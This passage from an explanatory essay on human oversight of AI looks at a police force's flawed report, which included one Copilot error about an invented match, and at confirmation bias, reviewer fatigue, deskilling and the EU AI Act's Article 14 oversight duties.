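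The dates don't support Computing's headline, which attributes the decision to ban the supporters to the AI error. The group confirmed its advice eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report, and recordings show that the police briefing on 16 October didn't include the report's new inaccuracies. But Cooke says the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, so an earlier influence is possible. The invented match could also have affected a later decision, because the group meant to use the report to reconsider the whole matter.

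Cooke attributes only one of the eight errors to AI. Checking Copilot's answer against a fixture list would have left the other seven. Most of these made the disorder in Amsterdam look worse or blamed more of it on Maccabi supporters. Careless, unbiased errors would be more likely to include some that played down the disorder or the supporters' part in it.

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) explains that the force failed to stay open-minded and treated new information as support for what it already believed. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

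The force asked only Dutch police about their experience. According to a copy of the government's statement to Parliament on Westminster Brief, Maccabi's more recent matches in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark had been more peaceful, but nobody asked the police there. The force also consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after making its recommendation. A search for contrary evidence would have included both groups beforehand.

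The force's intelligence structure should have checked the report, but some of the material bypassed it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force's most senior leaders approved the report. Cooke thinks the recommendation needed more challenge inside the force. By arguing so strongly and sending unusually many senior officers to the meetings, the police also made it hard for the advisory group to disagree.

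Recording their view before using Copilot would probably have made little difference, since nothing suggests that its answer led the officers to abandon a correct view. They needed each claim traced to its source by someone who hadn't been involved in the decision. A company needs the same check when its directors agree on an acquisition and then ask for a paper setting out the case for it.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament in January 2026 that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. The JC, a Jewish newspaper that had questioned the force's account early on, says MPs found in a later report that the police had made further use of AI research to justify the ban.

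### Limited time and loss of practice

Most reviewers don't have time to trace every claim to its source. Someone with six hours a day for review can spend three minutes on each of 120 summaries, or 90 minutes on each of four original documents. In three minutes, a reviewer may spot an odd sentence but won't discover that a lease summary omits the duty to replace the roof. If the largest contracts account for most of the possible loss, the company would do better to have someone read those in full and check the rest less thoroughly. It could also limit the number of overrides, as the vending company did, so that staff spend their time on the changes they are surest of.

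A reviewer's attention may fade as the AI improves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this among the ways human review fails, along with not intervening when a system encounters an unfamiliar case. If an AI system makes one error in 50 cases, a reviewer who checks 25 a day will see an error every other day on average, but at one in 1,000, only about every eight weeks. A manager can check whether the reviewer is still paying attention by occasionally inserting a case with a known error and removing it before anyone acts on it.

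Staff who only approve an AI system's answers may also become worse at producing their own. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates from pooled experiments don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Sending people only the uncertain cases could make the problem worse, because new employees would never practise on ordinary ones.

A company could withhold the AI's answer from staff in some randomly chosen cases. This would keep staff in practice and show how well they do alone, which the company needs to know to judge whether their review is worthwhile. The company would lose some accuracy on those cases if the AI is better, so it should draw them from decisions where a mistake would do little harm.

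### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 will also require organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

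High-risk uses include recruiting and evaluating workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Forecasting sandwich sales, restocking vending machines or summarising a lease would not normally count, so most of the business decisions discussed so far fall outside Article 14.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

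Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each review or require a company to show that its reviewers improve on the system's decisions. An employer could teach its recruiters about automation bias and give them a button to reject the AI's ranking, but allow them only 30 seconds per applicant. Even with up to an hour for the task and an explicit warning, 40% of the trained BCG consultants chose the wrong brand.
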